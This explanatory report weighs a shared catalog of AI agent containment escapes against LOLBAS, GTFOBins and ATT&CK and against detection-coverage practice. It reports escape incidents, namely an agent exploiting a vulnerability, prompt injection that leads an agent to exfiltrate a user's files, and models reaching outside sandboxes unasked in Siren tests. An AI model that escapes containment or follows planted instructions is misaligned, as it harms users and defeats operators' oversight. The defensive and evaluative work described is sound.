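# Shared catalogs of AI agent containment escapes

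## Agents, sandboxes and what a catalog of escapes would record

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. Besides returning text like a plain chatbot, it can run code, read and write files, call other programs and send requests over a network. It usually works in a loop in which the model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result becomes input for the model's next step. Companies use agents to write software and do office work, and researchers test them, sometimes by having them break into practice computers. Operators therefore use containment, meaning technical limits that keep an agent's actions inside a chosen environment. An escape happens when an agent reaches a system or data that the operators meant to keep from it, whether through a flaw or through an oversight in the setup.

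Several escapes became public in 2026, mostly through blog posts by the companies involved. Computer security practitioners already keep shared catalogs of attack methods, with one entry per method in a fixed format, and use them to write detection rules and tests. Whether this practice would work for agents depends first on what an entry would record.

### Why operators put agents in sandboxes

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a sandbox as an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that evaluators need sandboxes to watch what a model does without letting it do real harm.

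Companies that sell agents have a further reason to use sandboxes instead of asking a person to approve each action. *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), published by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each as the requests piled up. Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets the agent write inside its working folder and blocks network access by default, and permission requests fell by 84%.

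A sandbox's protection also does not depend on who is at fault. The user may ask for something harmful, the model may do something harmful unasked, or an outsider may plant instructions in a file the agent reads. In all of these cases, credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it. Training and automatic filters, by contrast, only change what a model tends to do. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that hid a request to send out login credentials among ordinary setup steps. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, the filters had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have prevented the leak.

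A human intruder must first find a way to run code on the target machine, but an operator deliberately gives an agent that ability, as Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. Containing the agent therefore depends entirely on the sandbox.

### Containers and virtual machines

Most sandboxes are containers, virtual machines or one inside the other. The two differ in how they use the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices for every program.

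A container gives a program its own view of the filesystem, the network and the list of running processes. It holds only the application and its libraries, and relies on the kernel of the host (the machine it runs on) for everything else, as *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) describes. A virtual machine contains a whole operating system, including its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor gives it virtual hardware and separates it from the host.

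A flaw in the host's kernel may let an agent escape a container, whereas an agent that takes over a virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. MITRE, a US nonprofit that maintains several reference catalogs for security teams, notes in *MID-015*, its page on containers, that kernels typically have a larger attack surface (more places where hostile input can arrive) than hypervisors. It therefore treats containers as generally weaker isolation, though they use less computing power. Marchand and colleagues cite a survey of more than 200 vulnerabilities in container software, and advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it. Much open-source agent software still relies on plain containers for speed and compatibility.

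Running an agent inside a virtual machine can make it harder to monitor. When Anthropic put Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, inside one, corporate customers found that their monitoring software no longer showed what the agent was doing, only a single opaque process. Anthropic offers event logs that can be collected afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. Even with a good catalog of escapes, detection rules can't work without logs.

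### Three events under one word

Press coverage in 2026 used "escape" loosely. Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, compared the headlines with the companies' own disclosures and found three kinds of failure, which differ in what went wrong with the containment, and a controlled experiment that readers could easily mistake for a fourth.

In the first, the agent exploits a flaw in the isolation. OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment by using a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the summary in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported the case in Fortune under the headline *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test environment*. OpenAI called it a "security incident during model evaluation" in the title of its own notice.

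In the second, somebody has set up the isolation wrongly. According to Anthropic's assessment of the model's behavior, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. Muncaster (2026) covered this case under the headline *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies*. The breaches were real, but Claude did not have to break a barrier to get onto the internet.

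In the third, the agent uses access it has for one purpose to do something else. Claude Cowork had permission to contact Anthropic's servers, which it needs to work. Outsiders reported a case in which instructions hidden in a file led it to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The security firm Pillar Security titled a set of similar findings *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, although Miner notes that the agent did not break its sandbox in any of them. The agent wrote a file, as it was allowed to, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran what was in the file.

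The distinction matters mainly because different people have to make each repair. The vendor has to patch a flaw, while the operator has to correct a wrong setting, which no patch will fix. In the third case, the product's designers have to narrow the permission, and they may not have realized how broad it was. Anthropic, for example, had thought of its list of approved internet addresses as a list of safe destinations, and came to see that approving an address allowed an agent to do everything it could do there.

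A catalog would also have trouble deciding which cases of the third kind to include. An agent that deletes a file it had permission to edit may have overstepped its task, but it has not escaped containment. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, treats benign but out-of-scope actions as a failure separate from broken isolation. One of the surveyed papers measured such actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting, and none of the papers on access control addressed them. A catalog that included them all would become a general list of agent misbehavior. The workable test is probably whether the agent reached a system or data that the operator meant to keep from it, which would include the Cowork case and exclude the deleted file. Applying the test requires knowing what the operator intended, which is not always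 written down.

### Four kinds of record

Security and AI researchers already keep several kinds of shared records, which are easiest to tell apart by what counts as one entry in each. An invented case illustrates the difference.

A town library uses an agent to update the opening hours on its website. The agent runs in a container that should have access to only one folder, but the technician who set it up also shared its parent folder. The holiday calendar is missing from the agent's folder, so the agent finds a copy in the neighboring staff folder, reads it and gets the hours right. Nobody is harmed, and the technician notices the setup mistake a week later.

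| Record | One entry is | What it would store about the library |
|---|---|---|
| Technique catalog | a method | Reading the host's files through a folder shared too widely; the setup that makes this possible, the traces it leaves in file-access logs, the way to prevent it. No library and no date. |
| Vulnerability list | a flaw in a product | Nothing. The container software did what the technician told it to do. |
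| Incident database | an event | The date, the library, the agent, the calendar it read, the absence of harm, the technician's report. |
| Benchmark | a task with a score | A practice container with the same mistake and a marker file outside the permitted folder; the share of attempts in which an agent fetches the marker. |

The vulnerability list, whose row is empty, is the most established of these records. The main public one is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each disclosed flaw a number. Rashidi checked four CVE entries that bear on coding agents. One concerns versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111, which could run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project. It has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and the entry tells a defender which product to update and to which version. When the cause is one technician's wrong setting, there is no product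 to update. Uses of legitimate access may or may not get an entry, depending on whether a vendor accepts that its design was at fault. Miner reports that one of the Pillar findings, in the code editor Cursor, received a CVE number and that Cursor's makers fixed it in version 3.0.0.

A technique catalog can include all of these because it describes methods without assigning blame. Its fixed format makes it useful. MITRE's page on containers, an entry in a catalog of defenses for embedded devices, has an identifier, a level of difficulty, a description, a mapping to an industrial security standard and a list of references. A team can load a few hundred such entries into its software and check which ones its rules address. LOLBAS and GTFOBins, which list legitimate system tools that attackers misuse, apply the same idea to attack methods. The format omits frequency and consequences, so nobody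 could tell from the technique entry alone whether the library's mishap happened once or happens every day.

An incident database records consequences, and with enough reports it gives at least a rough idea of how often incidents happen. But the method appears only in the narrative of each report, if the reporter knew it at all, and a defender has to extract it.

Unlike the others, benchmarks can produce a score for a particular model, but what the score means depends on the test. SandboxEscapeBench, built by Marchand and colleagues, measures an agent's ability to escape. The agent is placed in a practice container with known weaknesses and told to get out, and a run succeeds if it brings back a string of text from a file outside. Siren, built by O'Rahilly and Kaviani, gives Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weak sandboxes, with something outside that would help finish the job.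 Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases without being asked to. The library's agent is closer to the Siren cases because it was not trying to escape, so its score on SandboxEscapeBench would be of little use in predicting whether it would open the staff folder.

### The containment guidelines of 2017

Researchers were worrying about containment well before there were agents to contain. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, had in mind a future system with human-level ability or more, which might falsify its own tests or hack its way onto the internet. They did not think containment could make such a system safe for good. They wanted it as a way of testing the system while researchers worked on something better, and they split the problem into seven parts:

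- threat modeling, or working out what the system might want and be able to do;
- the tradeoff between security and usability;
- concrete mechanisms, such as virtual machines and physical disconnection from networks;
- the management of sensitive information, including information the system itself should not have;
- human factors, since staff make mistakes and a persuasive system could manipulate them;
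- tripwires, which monitor the system and shut it down when something looks wrong;
- graceful degradation, meaning layers of defense that still hold when one of them has a bug.

Babcock and colleagues also graded containment by how much it burdens the people who use it. Heavy containment might allow a system to answer only a few yes-or-no questions. Medium containment adds a modest burden, such as independent supervision in real time. Light containment is convenient enough for researchers to adopt without complaint, and includes hardware virtualization, network firewalls and software sandboxes. The containers and virtual machines that hold agents today count as light containment. The researchers argued that developers in a race would reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind.

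Their evidence that existing tools would not be enough came from the CVE list, a shared record of software vulnerabilities. They searched it for common sandboxing and virtualization products, and every major one they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They advised designers to check a component's history in such databases before relying on it. The advice is sound, but a search for product flaws would not have revealed a test environment that somebody had connected to the internet by mistake.

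The guidelines' advice on sensitive information is the most relevant to a public catalog. Babcock and colleagues reasoned that a system trying to escape would benefit from knowing about its barriers, and that software manuals or books on cybersecurity could help it. They thought hiding such material was feasible because researchers control everything a contained system learns. Developers of language models no longer control training data this closely. They train on enormous quantities of public text, which could include a public catalog of escapes. Human attackers could also read the catalog. Security specialists call such information dual use because it helps both defenders and attackers.

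A shared, structured record of escapes would therefore be worth keeping only if it did more than existing lists to help evaluators find weaknesses in their sandboxes before an agent does, or to help defenders notice escapes they would otherwise miss. It would also take work to maintain, companies are reluctant to report their own failures, and the record could help attackers and the agents themselves.

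## LOLBAS and GTFOBins, catalogs of misused system tools

The closest existing models for a shared catalog of AI agent containment escapes are LOLBAS, which covers Windows, and GTFOBins, which covers Unix-like systems such as Linux. Volunteers have maintained both since 2018. They document attacks that security specialists call "living off the land," in which an intruder uses legitimate tools already installed on the system. The intruder then has less need to bring in malicious software, which an antivirus product might recognize, and the activity looks much like an administrator's.

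### Origins and size

Christopher Campbell and Matt Graeber coined the phrase "living off the land" at DerbyCon 3, a 2013 security conference, according to the LOLBAS Project's *Living Off The Land Binaries and Scripts (and now also Libraries)* (2018). In a later Twitter discussion about what to call the programs, Philip Goh proposed "LOLBins" ("bins" is short for binaries, or compiled programs). The name won 69% of the vote in an internet poll. A user posting as @bohops then suggested "LOLScripts."

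LOLBAS began as three separate lists of binaries, libraries and scripts before moving to a dedicated project in June 2018. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, dates the GTFOBins repository to May 21, 2018. The makers of *gtfo*, a program for searching both catalogs, credit the creation of GTFOBins to two people known as norbemi and cyrus_and.

Published counts of LOLBAS entries differ. HackingPC, a security website, gives over 200 for 2026, while *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on detecting this kind of attack, gives at least 347. The lower figure better fits the size of LOLBAS's own data file. One entry can list several misuses of the same program, so the two figures may count different things. The GTFOBins project description gives no total.

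Neither catalog is complete. Researchers at the security-testing company Pentera (2023) searched for Windows files missing from LOLBAS and found 12. They later used AI to help search for more Linux tools.

GTFOBins has a narrower premise than LOLBAS, listing programs that can get a user around local security restrictions on a badly configured system. For example, an administrator might let a colleague run one text editor with administrator rights to change a settings file. Many editors can also start other programs, which then run with the same rights. The permission was wider than the administrator realized, even though the editor has no flaw. Anthropic made much the same mistake with Claude Cowork's list of approved internet addresses.

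### What LOLBAS accepts and refuses

The LOLBAS Project sets three conditions for listing a file. The file must carry Microsoft's digital signature and either come with Windows or be available from Microsoft. It must have some "unexpected" function, since the maintainers consider it "not interesting to document intended use cases." That function must be useful to a red team (specialists who attack an organization to test it) or to an advanced persistent threat (APT), a skilled and often state-backed attacker who stays in a network for a long time.

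The functions that count include:

- running or compiling code;
- downloading, uploading or copying files;
- staying on a computer after a restart;
- getting past the Windows prompt for administrator approval;
- stealing credentials, reading other programs' memory or spying on the user;
- altering logs, or making a trusted program load a hostile library.

LOLBAS makes one exception to its rule against listing intended uses. Some organizations use allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run. A signed Microsoft tool that runs any code it receives gets around this protection, so LOLBAS accepts such tools even when running code is their purpose.

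The maintainers also do not list a program just because it can be made to send a user's login response to another machine, where an attacker may be able to exploit it. Most Windows programs allow this, so listing them would not help a defender know what to look for. The maintainers make exceptions for programs that send the response through an unusual network port or permit direct theft of credentials.

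The first version of LOLBAS accepted software from any "reputable" vendor or open-source group. The present rule probably saves the volunteers a lot of trouble, because a signature is easier to check than a reputation, but it excludes tools that attackers use heavily. Markovic (2026), in *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in*, reported that attackers had misused remote monitoring and management software, which IT staff use to control computers from a distance, in 45% of the endpoint incidents that the security company Huntress recorded in the first quarter of 2026. Most such software comes from other vendors and so falls outside the catalog.

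The condition about unexpected functions is harder to apply, and the maintainers don't seem to apply it strictly. The catalog includes an old Windows task scheduler whose listed misuse is scheduling a task. Frederick Barr-Smith, then at Oxford University, contributed that entry while studying how malware uses system tools. In *Survivalism*, Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues found that unexpected functions made up less than 2% of the tool use they measured. Malware mostly used the tools for what they were built to do, such as editing settings or stopping other programs. An agent catalog that required unexpected functions would probably also miss many cases, including ones like those in the Siren tests.

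Contributors propose an entry by filling in a template and submitting it through the code-sharing site GitHub. Volunteer maintainers decide what to approve, and the project's change history also contains references to automated checks on the template. None of the three conditions requires that a real attacker has used the function, so defenders need other sources to find out which of the possible misuses in the catalog are common.

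### What an entry contains

The LOLBAS Project also publishes the catalog as a data file in which every entry has the same fields. One example is the entry for Certutil, a Windows program for managing certificates (digital documents that prove a website's or program's identity).

| Field | What it records | In the Certutil entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The program's normal purpose | Managing certificates |
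| Author and date | Who contributed the entry, and when | Oddvar Moe, May 2018 |
| Uses | Example commands, with an attacker's reason for each | Seven examples |
| Category | The kind of function | Download, encode, decode, hide data in a secondary part of a file |
| Privileges | The rights an attacker needs first | An ordinary user's |
| ATT&CK number | The matching technique in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of attackers' methods | Four different numbers |
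| Operating system | The versions on which the use works | Mostly Windows Vista to Windows 11 |
| Path | Where the genuine file sits | Two folders |
| Detection | Links to rules, and traces to look for | Eight rules from three collections; three traces |
| Resources | Links to the original research | Four links |

The detection field saves defenders the most work. Of the catalog's first twelve entries alphabetically, eleven link to at least one ready-made detection rule. The remaining entry, added in July 2025, only describes a trace that the misuse leaves. The example commands are as useful to attackers as they are to defenders.

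Filigran (2026) makes a platform for organizing information about threats and offers a converter that turns each LOLBAS entry into a record on that platform, including the entry's description and known misuses.

### Why a feature needs an entry

Certutil's ability to download files doesn't belong in a list of vulnerabilities because it is a feature. Removing it might break scripts that companies depend on. Its LOLBAS entry is more than eight years old and still applies to Windows 11.

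Defenders can sometimes block a tool outright. Microsoft publishes a list of its own programs that it recommends blocking unless an organization has a good reason to run them, and LOLBAS entries link to the list where it applies. But administrators need many of the listed programs every day. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), other US agencies, and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published a guide to living off the land (CISA, 2024). The agencies list both LOLBAS and GTFOBins as resources and advise defenders not to block or limit system tools indiscriminately.

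CISA recommends restricting each tool to the people who need it and watching for unusual use. Its red teams often find that standard users can run tools meant for administrators. According to CISA, defenders often wrongly assume that a legitimate administrative tool is safe to allow everywhere.

Defenders can use LOLBAS to learn which of the hundreds of programs on a Windows computer deserve attention and what their misuse looks like. Without the catalog, each organization would have to discover this itself or learn it from an intrusion.

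### From an entry to a detection rule

Detection engineering is the work of writing, testing and maintaining rules that flag hostile activity in logs. It starts from the difference between expected and unusual use. An administrator normally uses Certutil to inspect or install certificates, while an intruder might use it to download a hostile program. The Certutil file is identical in both cases and has the same valid signature, so scanning it can't distinguish them. Defenders have to look at the options given to Certutil, the account that ran it, the program that started it and the address it contacted.

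A rule works only if a log records those details. Windows can record each program as it starts, including the full command. But CISA warns that default settings rarely capture everything a defender needs, and that some vendors charge extra for more detailed logs. According to *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (2021), most organizations did not turn on the logging that would help. A diary entry at SANS ISC, a volunteer-run service that tracks attacks, recommends the LOLBAS list and advises readers to log the use of tools like those on it.

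The rule raises an alert when the log shows Certutil starting with an option that makes it download something. Security products use different languages for writing such rules. Sigma is an open, vendor-neutral format with a public collection of rules that detection engineers review for one another. LOLBAS entries link to many of these rules. Fortinet, which sells a commercial monitoring product, lists Sigma rules among its own and names their authors, so a volunteer's rule can reach companies that use commercial products.

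The defender then tunes the rule. On its first day, it may raise alerts about the company's own update script. After confirming that these alerts are harmless, the defender excludes the script only when it runs under the same account and on the same servers. Excluding the whole program would be quicker but would make the rule useless. CISA's red teams regularly find such broad exceptions for PsExec, a Microsoft tool for running programs on other computers, because administrators use it so much. The agency suggests labeling each alert with the maturity of its rule, so responders know how far to trust it.

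Rules can also be too narrow. CISA notes that many Windows commands work in a shortened form, which a rule written for the full wording would miss. Detectors that learn from examples have the same problem. *SENTINEL* reports that an earlier detector, LOLWTC, was about 94% accurate in validation, but 52% accurate on commands from Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that US agencies attribute to the Chinese state, and 48% accurate on disguised commands.

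LOLBAS also covers normal use in much less detail than misuse. It usually describes a program's legitimate purpose in one line, so defenders have to learn from local logs how administrators use it. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) kept two lists for each Windows tool, one of known misuses and one of ordinary functions, and used a language model to write example commands from both as training data for a detector. An agent catalog could, from the start, record beside each escape the legitimate activity that most resembles it.

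### Two hostile runs among ten thousand

Even a rule that rarely makes a mistake can produce mostly false alerts. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the staff and software of a large company run a listed tool 10,000 times a day for legitimate reasons, and an intruder runs it twice. A rule catches both hostile runs and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones, which makes 100 false alerts. The share of alerts that are true is

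hostile runs flagged ÷ (hostile runs flagged + legitimate runs flagged) = 2 ÷ (2 + 100) ≈ 2%.

If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, the 102 alerts from this one rule about one tool take eight and a half hours a day. On most days there would be no intruder, so every alert would be false. People who hear that a rule correctly classifies 99% of legitimate runs tend to expect most of its alerts to be true. This mistake, called the base-rate fallacy, comes from ignoring how rare hostile runs are.

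Tuning can help a great deal, as long as the exclusions do not hide the intruder:

| Invented case | False alerts | Hostile runs caught | Alerts in all | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning: the rule flags 1% of legitimate runs | 100 | 2 | 102 | 2% |
| After tuning: it flags 0.1% | 10 | 2 | 12 | 17% |
| After tuning, but an exclusion hides one hostile run | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9% |

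*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) discusses the fallacy for this kind of rule. Its detector combined fixed patterns with a trained classifier and found many hostile commands that Windows Defender and similar products missed, but the paper leaves further ways of reducing false alerts to future work.

Misuse of system tools could be harder or easier to detect when AI agents run them. An agent may run far more commands in a day than a person does, which raises the number of legitimate runs. But a sandbox often has one job, so its normal activity may cover a narrower range than an office network's. CISA advises defenders to define in advance which machines and accounts an automated system may affect, and at what times of day. This is easier to do for a backup program than for an agent that decides how to carry out a task.

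### What the security products missed

*Survivalism* is the largest study of living off the land so far. Barr-Smith and colleagues collected nine datasets containing 31.8 million samples of Windows software, almost all malware, and obtained about 16 million reports of what the samples did when run in a test environment. They searched the reports for system tools, using LOLBAS as one of their lists, and sorted the uses into nine purposes, such as running other code, changing settings and gathering information about the network.

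On average, 9.41% of ordinary malware used at least one such tool, ranging from about 5% to 13% across datasets. Among samples from APT groups, the share was 26.26%. The researchers consider their figures a lower bound because some malware stays inactive when it detects a test environment. They also looked only at malware files, not at intruders who type commands themselves.

Legitimate programs used the tools too, in 2.05% of cases, so malware was between four and five times as likely to use one. If one program in a thousand on a network were malicious (again an invented number), a program that used one of these tools would still have a less than 0.5% chance of being malicious. Running other code was the most common purpose in both groups, but gathering information about the network and making changes that survive a restart were more typical of malware, so rules about them should produce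 fewer false alerts.

The researchers also tested ten popular antivirus products. Against each product, they used six well-known Windows tools to start a program that let them control the computer remotely. The products caught 4 of the 60 attacks. The researchers then sent every vendor a detailed report with more than 90 days' notice. Nine months after the first round, they repeated the tests with the same hostile programs, and the products caught 25. Three products caught all six tools, and two still caught none.

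When the researchers changed the hostile program but used the system tool in the same way, they got past the antivirus in 19 of those 25 cases. Many of the vendors had evidently learned to recognize the particular program in the report, not the method of starting it. Some told the researchers that a broader rule would cause too many false alerts.

The methods in these tests were already public, so publication alone had not led most vendors to detect them. The private reports probably did more, although the study had no comparison group and some vendors may have been working on the problem anyway. The study tested consumer antivirus products and left the monitoring systems that large organizations use to future work.

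### Changed rules and prevented attacks

Splunk's *Living Off The Land* (2022) provides the clearest evidence that LOLBAS changed what defenders do. Splunk sells software for searching logs and supplies detection rules with it. In February 2022, its research team compared those rules with LOLBAS and Sigma to find tools the rules did not yet cover. The team then checked which of these tools attackers were using and prioritized them over older curiosities. It tagged 73 detections as related to living off the land, only some of which were new.

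The count of 73 rules is also a poor measure of how much of the catalog Splunk covered, because more than a dozen of them concern a single Windows program that runs code from library files. The team did not report how many attacks the rules caught or how many false alerts they raised.

There are also smaller signs of influence. The antivirus company Kaspersky added detections after the *Survivalism* team's report, and one of them has "Lolbas" in its name. The researchers in turn contributed entries to LOLBAS for two Windows programs, the task scheduler and a network configuration tool.

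Even with better rules, defenders may not notice attacks. When CISA published its guide, both catalogs had been public for more than five years, but the agency wrote that its red teams frequently use publicly known techniques "with network defenders rarely detecting their activity." It attributed this mostly to conditions inside the organizations, which a catalog entry does not change. Many had no record of normal activity to compare with, kept their logging at default settings, or had too many untuned alerts for analysts to work through. Security staff often had little contact with the IT staff who could have told them which activity was legitimate, and in large organizations an investigation could take several months.

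None of this work measured whether the catalogs made attacks rarer or less successful. That would require comparing the misuse of a tool before and after its entry appeared, or comparing similar organizations with and without the resulting rules. Recent figures show only that the misuse is still common. According to The Hacker News' *Threat Actors Don’t Want Better Attacks. They Want Repeatable Ones* (2026), built-in tools appeared in 84% of the high-severity incidents recorded by the security company Bitdefender. That figure is not comparable with the 9.41% in *Survivalism*, which counted malware samples rather than incidents. It also doesn't prove that the catalogs failed, because such statistics include only detected attacks, and better rules could push the figure up.

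## MITRE ATT&CK and how detection coverage is measured

Splunk's team compared its rules with LOLBAS to find tools the rules did not yet address. Security teams more often make this comparison with MITRE's broader ATT&CK catalog. Coverage is the share of a given list that a set of rules or tests addresses. Companies now quote their ATT&CK coverage in advertisements and audits. A catalog of agent escapes would probably attract similar figures, so it matters how people calculate them and what the figures leave out.

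### Tactics, techniques, sub-techniques and procedures

ATT&CK describes attacks at four levels, which MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines:

- A tactic is the attacker's reason for an action, such as obtaining login credentials.
- A technique is the way the attacker pursues that goal, such as copying credentials that the computer has stored.
- A sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique, such as copying credentials from one particular part of Windows.
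- A procedure is a specific way of carrying out a technique, with a particular tool, that somebody has observed in a real attack.

A single procedure often involves several techniques. An intruder who uses a scripting language to insert code into a trusted program, and then copies passwords from memory, has used at least three.

MITRE arranges the tactics as the columns of a chart called the matrix, with the techniques as cells under each one. Defenders color in the cells that their rules address and call the result a heatmap.

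The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks had 96 techniques under nine tactics when MITRE first published it in May 2015. Version 20, dated October 13, 2026, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). MITRE takes most entries from public reports of real attacks, which LOLBAS does not require, and adds some from research on new methods that resemble what attackers already do.

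### From a research exercise to a sales figure

MITRE first wrote ATT&CK for its own experiments. In 2010 it set up a research program on a working part of its corporate network, according to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018). One team imitated known attackers while another searched the monitoring data for traces of them. Both teams worked from the same list of attackers' methods, which dates from September 2013. MITRE judged the program by how well the second team detected the listed techniques that the first team had actually carried out.

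Strom and colleagues also recommended the catalog for finding gaps in an organization's defenses and for comparing products before buying them. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) found at least 19 security companies that used ATT&CK in their advertising. The paper also cites a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge the products they had installed. A firm that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers often chose products by their advertised coverage and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure."

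A vendor can label a rule with a technique's number and count the technique as covered without anyone carrying out an attack to test the rule.

### Three results from the same rules

The basic calculation is simple:

coverage = listed entries that the rules detect ÷ all listed entries

Measured detection coverage depends on what is counted. For example, a hypothetical catalog lists 50 techniques with 4 procedures each. A company has rules for 40 of the techniques, so its coverage by technique is 80%. For each of those 40, the rules detect one to three procedures. They detect 70 of the 200 procedures in total, so coverage by procedure is 35%. Other organizations have reported 100 recent attacks, each using one procedure from the catalog. The company's rules would detect the procedures used in 60 of them, so coverage by reported attack is 60%.

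| Measure | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| By technique | 40 ÷ 50 | 80% |
| By procedure | 70 ÷ 200 | 35% |
| Weighted by observed use | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |

All three figures are correct. An advertisement would probably use the 80%, but the 35% matters more to an attacker who knows the rules, because the company would miss 130 listed procedures, including at least one for each of the 50 techniques. The weighted figure is higher than 35% because the attackers favor a few popular procedures and the company has focused on detecting those. It is the best guide to near-term detection as long as attackers keep favoring the same procedures.

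Procedure coverage is hard to measure in practice because nobody knows how many procedures a technique has. Strom and colleagues point out that attackers keep changing their methods, so defenders can't list them all in advance. The 4 in the example is only the number of procedures that somebody has written down.

The weighted figure can be too high because reports leave out attacks that nobody noticed. If another 50 attacks succeeded through procedures that the rules miss, the true figure would be 60 ÷ 150, or 40%.

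Weighting also requires a lot of data. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research center that MITRE runs with member companies, has collected reports of techniques seen in real attacks in its Sightings dataset. The Center's *Defenses in Summary* suggests using the data to assess existing products and plan defenses. Operators have so far disclosed too few agent escapes to support a comparable weighting.

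### What four collections of rules covered

In October 2022, Virkud and colleagues collected detection rules from three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, and from Sigma, a public collection of rules. The products check records of activity on individual computers. For each of the four rule sets, the researchers counted how many of the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK appeared on at least one rule's label. They did not run attacks to see whether the rules worked.

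| Collection | Rules with a label | Techniques with a rule | Coverage by technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% |

Many of the covered techniques had only rules that the vendors considered a low priority. Splunk and Elastic give each rule a risk score, which combines the likelihood that an alert indicates an attack with the damage the attack could do. When the researchers counted only high-risk rules, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. Carbon Black rates severity instead, and its high-severity rules covered 46%.

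The vendors also spread their rules very unevenly across techniques. Between 10% and 13% of techniques had only one rule, while Carbon Black had 142 rules for the technique of running hostile code through a trusted system program. That technique makes up a large part of what LOLBAS lists. A simple heatmap would show techniques with one rule and with 142 rules in the same green.

None of the three commercial products had a rule for 53 of the techniques, or 28%. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques to find out why, and sometimes found more than one reason for the same technique. For 21 of them, the suggested detection method would not work well, often because it would raise too many false alerts. Thirteen target systems other than the monitored computers, such as cloud servers. Eight, such as studying a company's social media pages, take place on outside platforms,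 where rules on the company's computers cannot detect them. The researchers found a reason for all but two of the techniques. They concluded that large parts of ATT&CK are unsuitable for this kind of rule, and that the vendors had probably not been negligent.

The figures are four years old, and ATT&CK has changed since. Splunk's 100 techniques were 52% of ATT&CK in 2022, but 100 techniques would be 44% of the current version, even if the rules worked as well as before. MITRE also reorganizes ATT&CK from time to time. In April 2026 it split the Defense Evasion tactic into two (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Bergeron and Robbins (2025) warn in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* that tools built on ATT&CK usually stay tied to the version they were written for, while MITRE updates ATT&CK twice a year.

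The detection rules a customer runs can also differ from those a vendor supplies. CardinalOps reported that companies' central monitoring systems missed 79% of ATT&CK techniques. On average, 13% of the rules in these systems could never raise an alert, because of problems such as misconfigured data sources and missing log fields, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*. CardinalOps sells software for finding gaps in detection, so it has a commercial interest in finding large ones, but counting only the rules' labels would include the broken rules.

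### When two products label the same behavior differently

Coverage figures from two products are comparable only if both vendors use the labels in the same way. Virkud and colleagues found 37 specific threats, such as a piece of malware or a known group of attackers, that at least two of the three commercial products named in their rules. For 19 of these, no two products shared a technique, and the labels matched completely for only one. Across all 37 threats, the products agreed on 12.5% of 296 labels.

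These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement, since a group of attackers does many things and two products may detect different ones. The researchers therefore also compared individual rules. Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of a common tool for looking up internet addresses. Elastic labeled this activity as communication with a server the attacker controls, while Splunk labeled it as data theft. Both labels fit MITRE's descriptions, but an analyst's conclusion about the intruder's aim could depend on the product.

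One MITRE staff member told the researchers that such variety might even be good. Virkud and colleagues accepted that it does little harm when experienced analysts use the labels to explain an alert. It is more serious when a buyer compares coverage percentages, because different vendors can assign the same rule to different cells.

Reviewers could easily disagree in the same way about agent escapes. In the invented library case, one reviewer might classify the agent's reading of the staff folder as the result of a wrong setting, and another as misuse of legitimate access. The maintainers of an agent catalog could reduce such disagreements by publishing worked examples that show which entry fits which event.

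### Ambiguous techniques

Even a correctly labeled action may be innocent. In *Context to Confidence*, Cunningham and Feffer (2026) define an ambiguous technique as one whose observable traces are not enough to show whether the intent is malicious. Strom and colleagues give the example of a Windows program that displays a computer's network settings and, like Certutil, has both hostile and everyday uses. They suggest that storing a record of each use may be enough "coverage," because an alert for every use would overwhelm analysts. But the record would not show an intruder who got the same information with a scripting tool.

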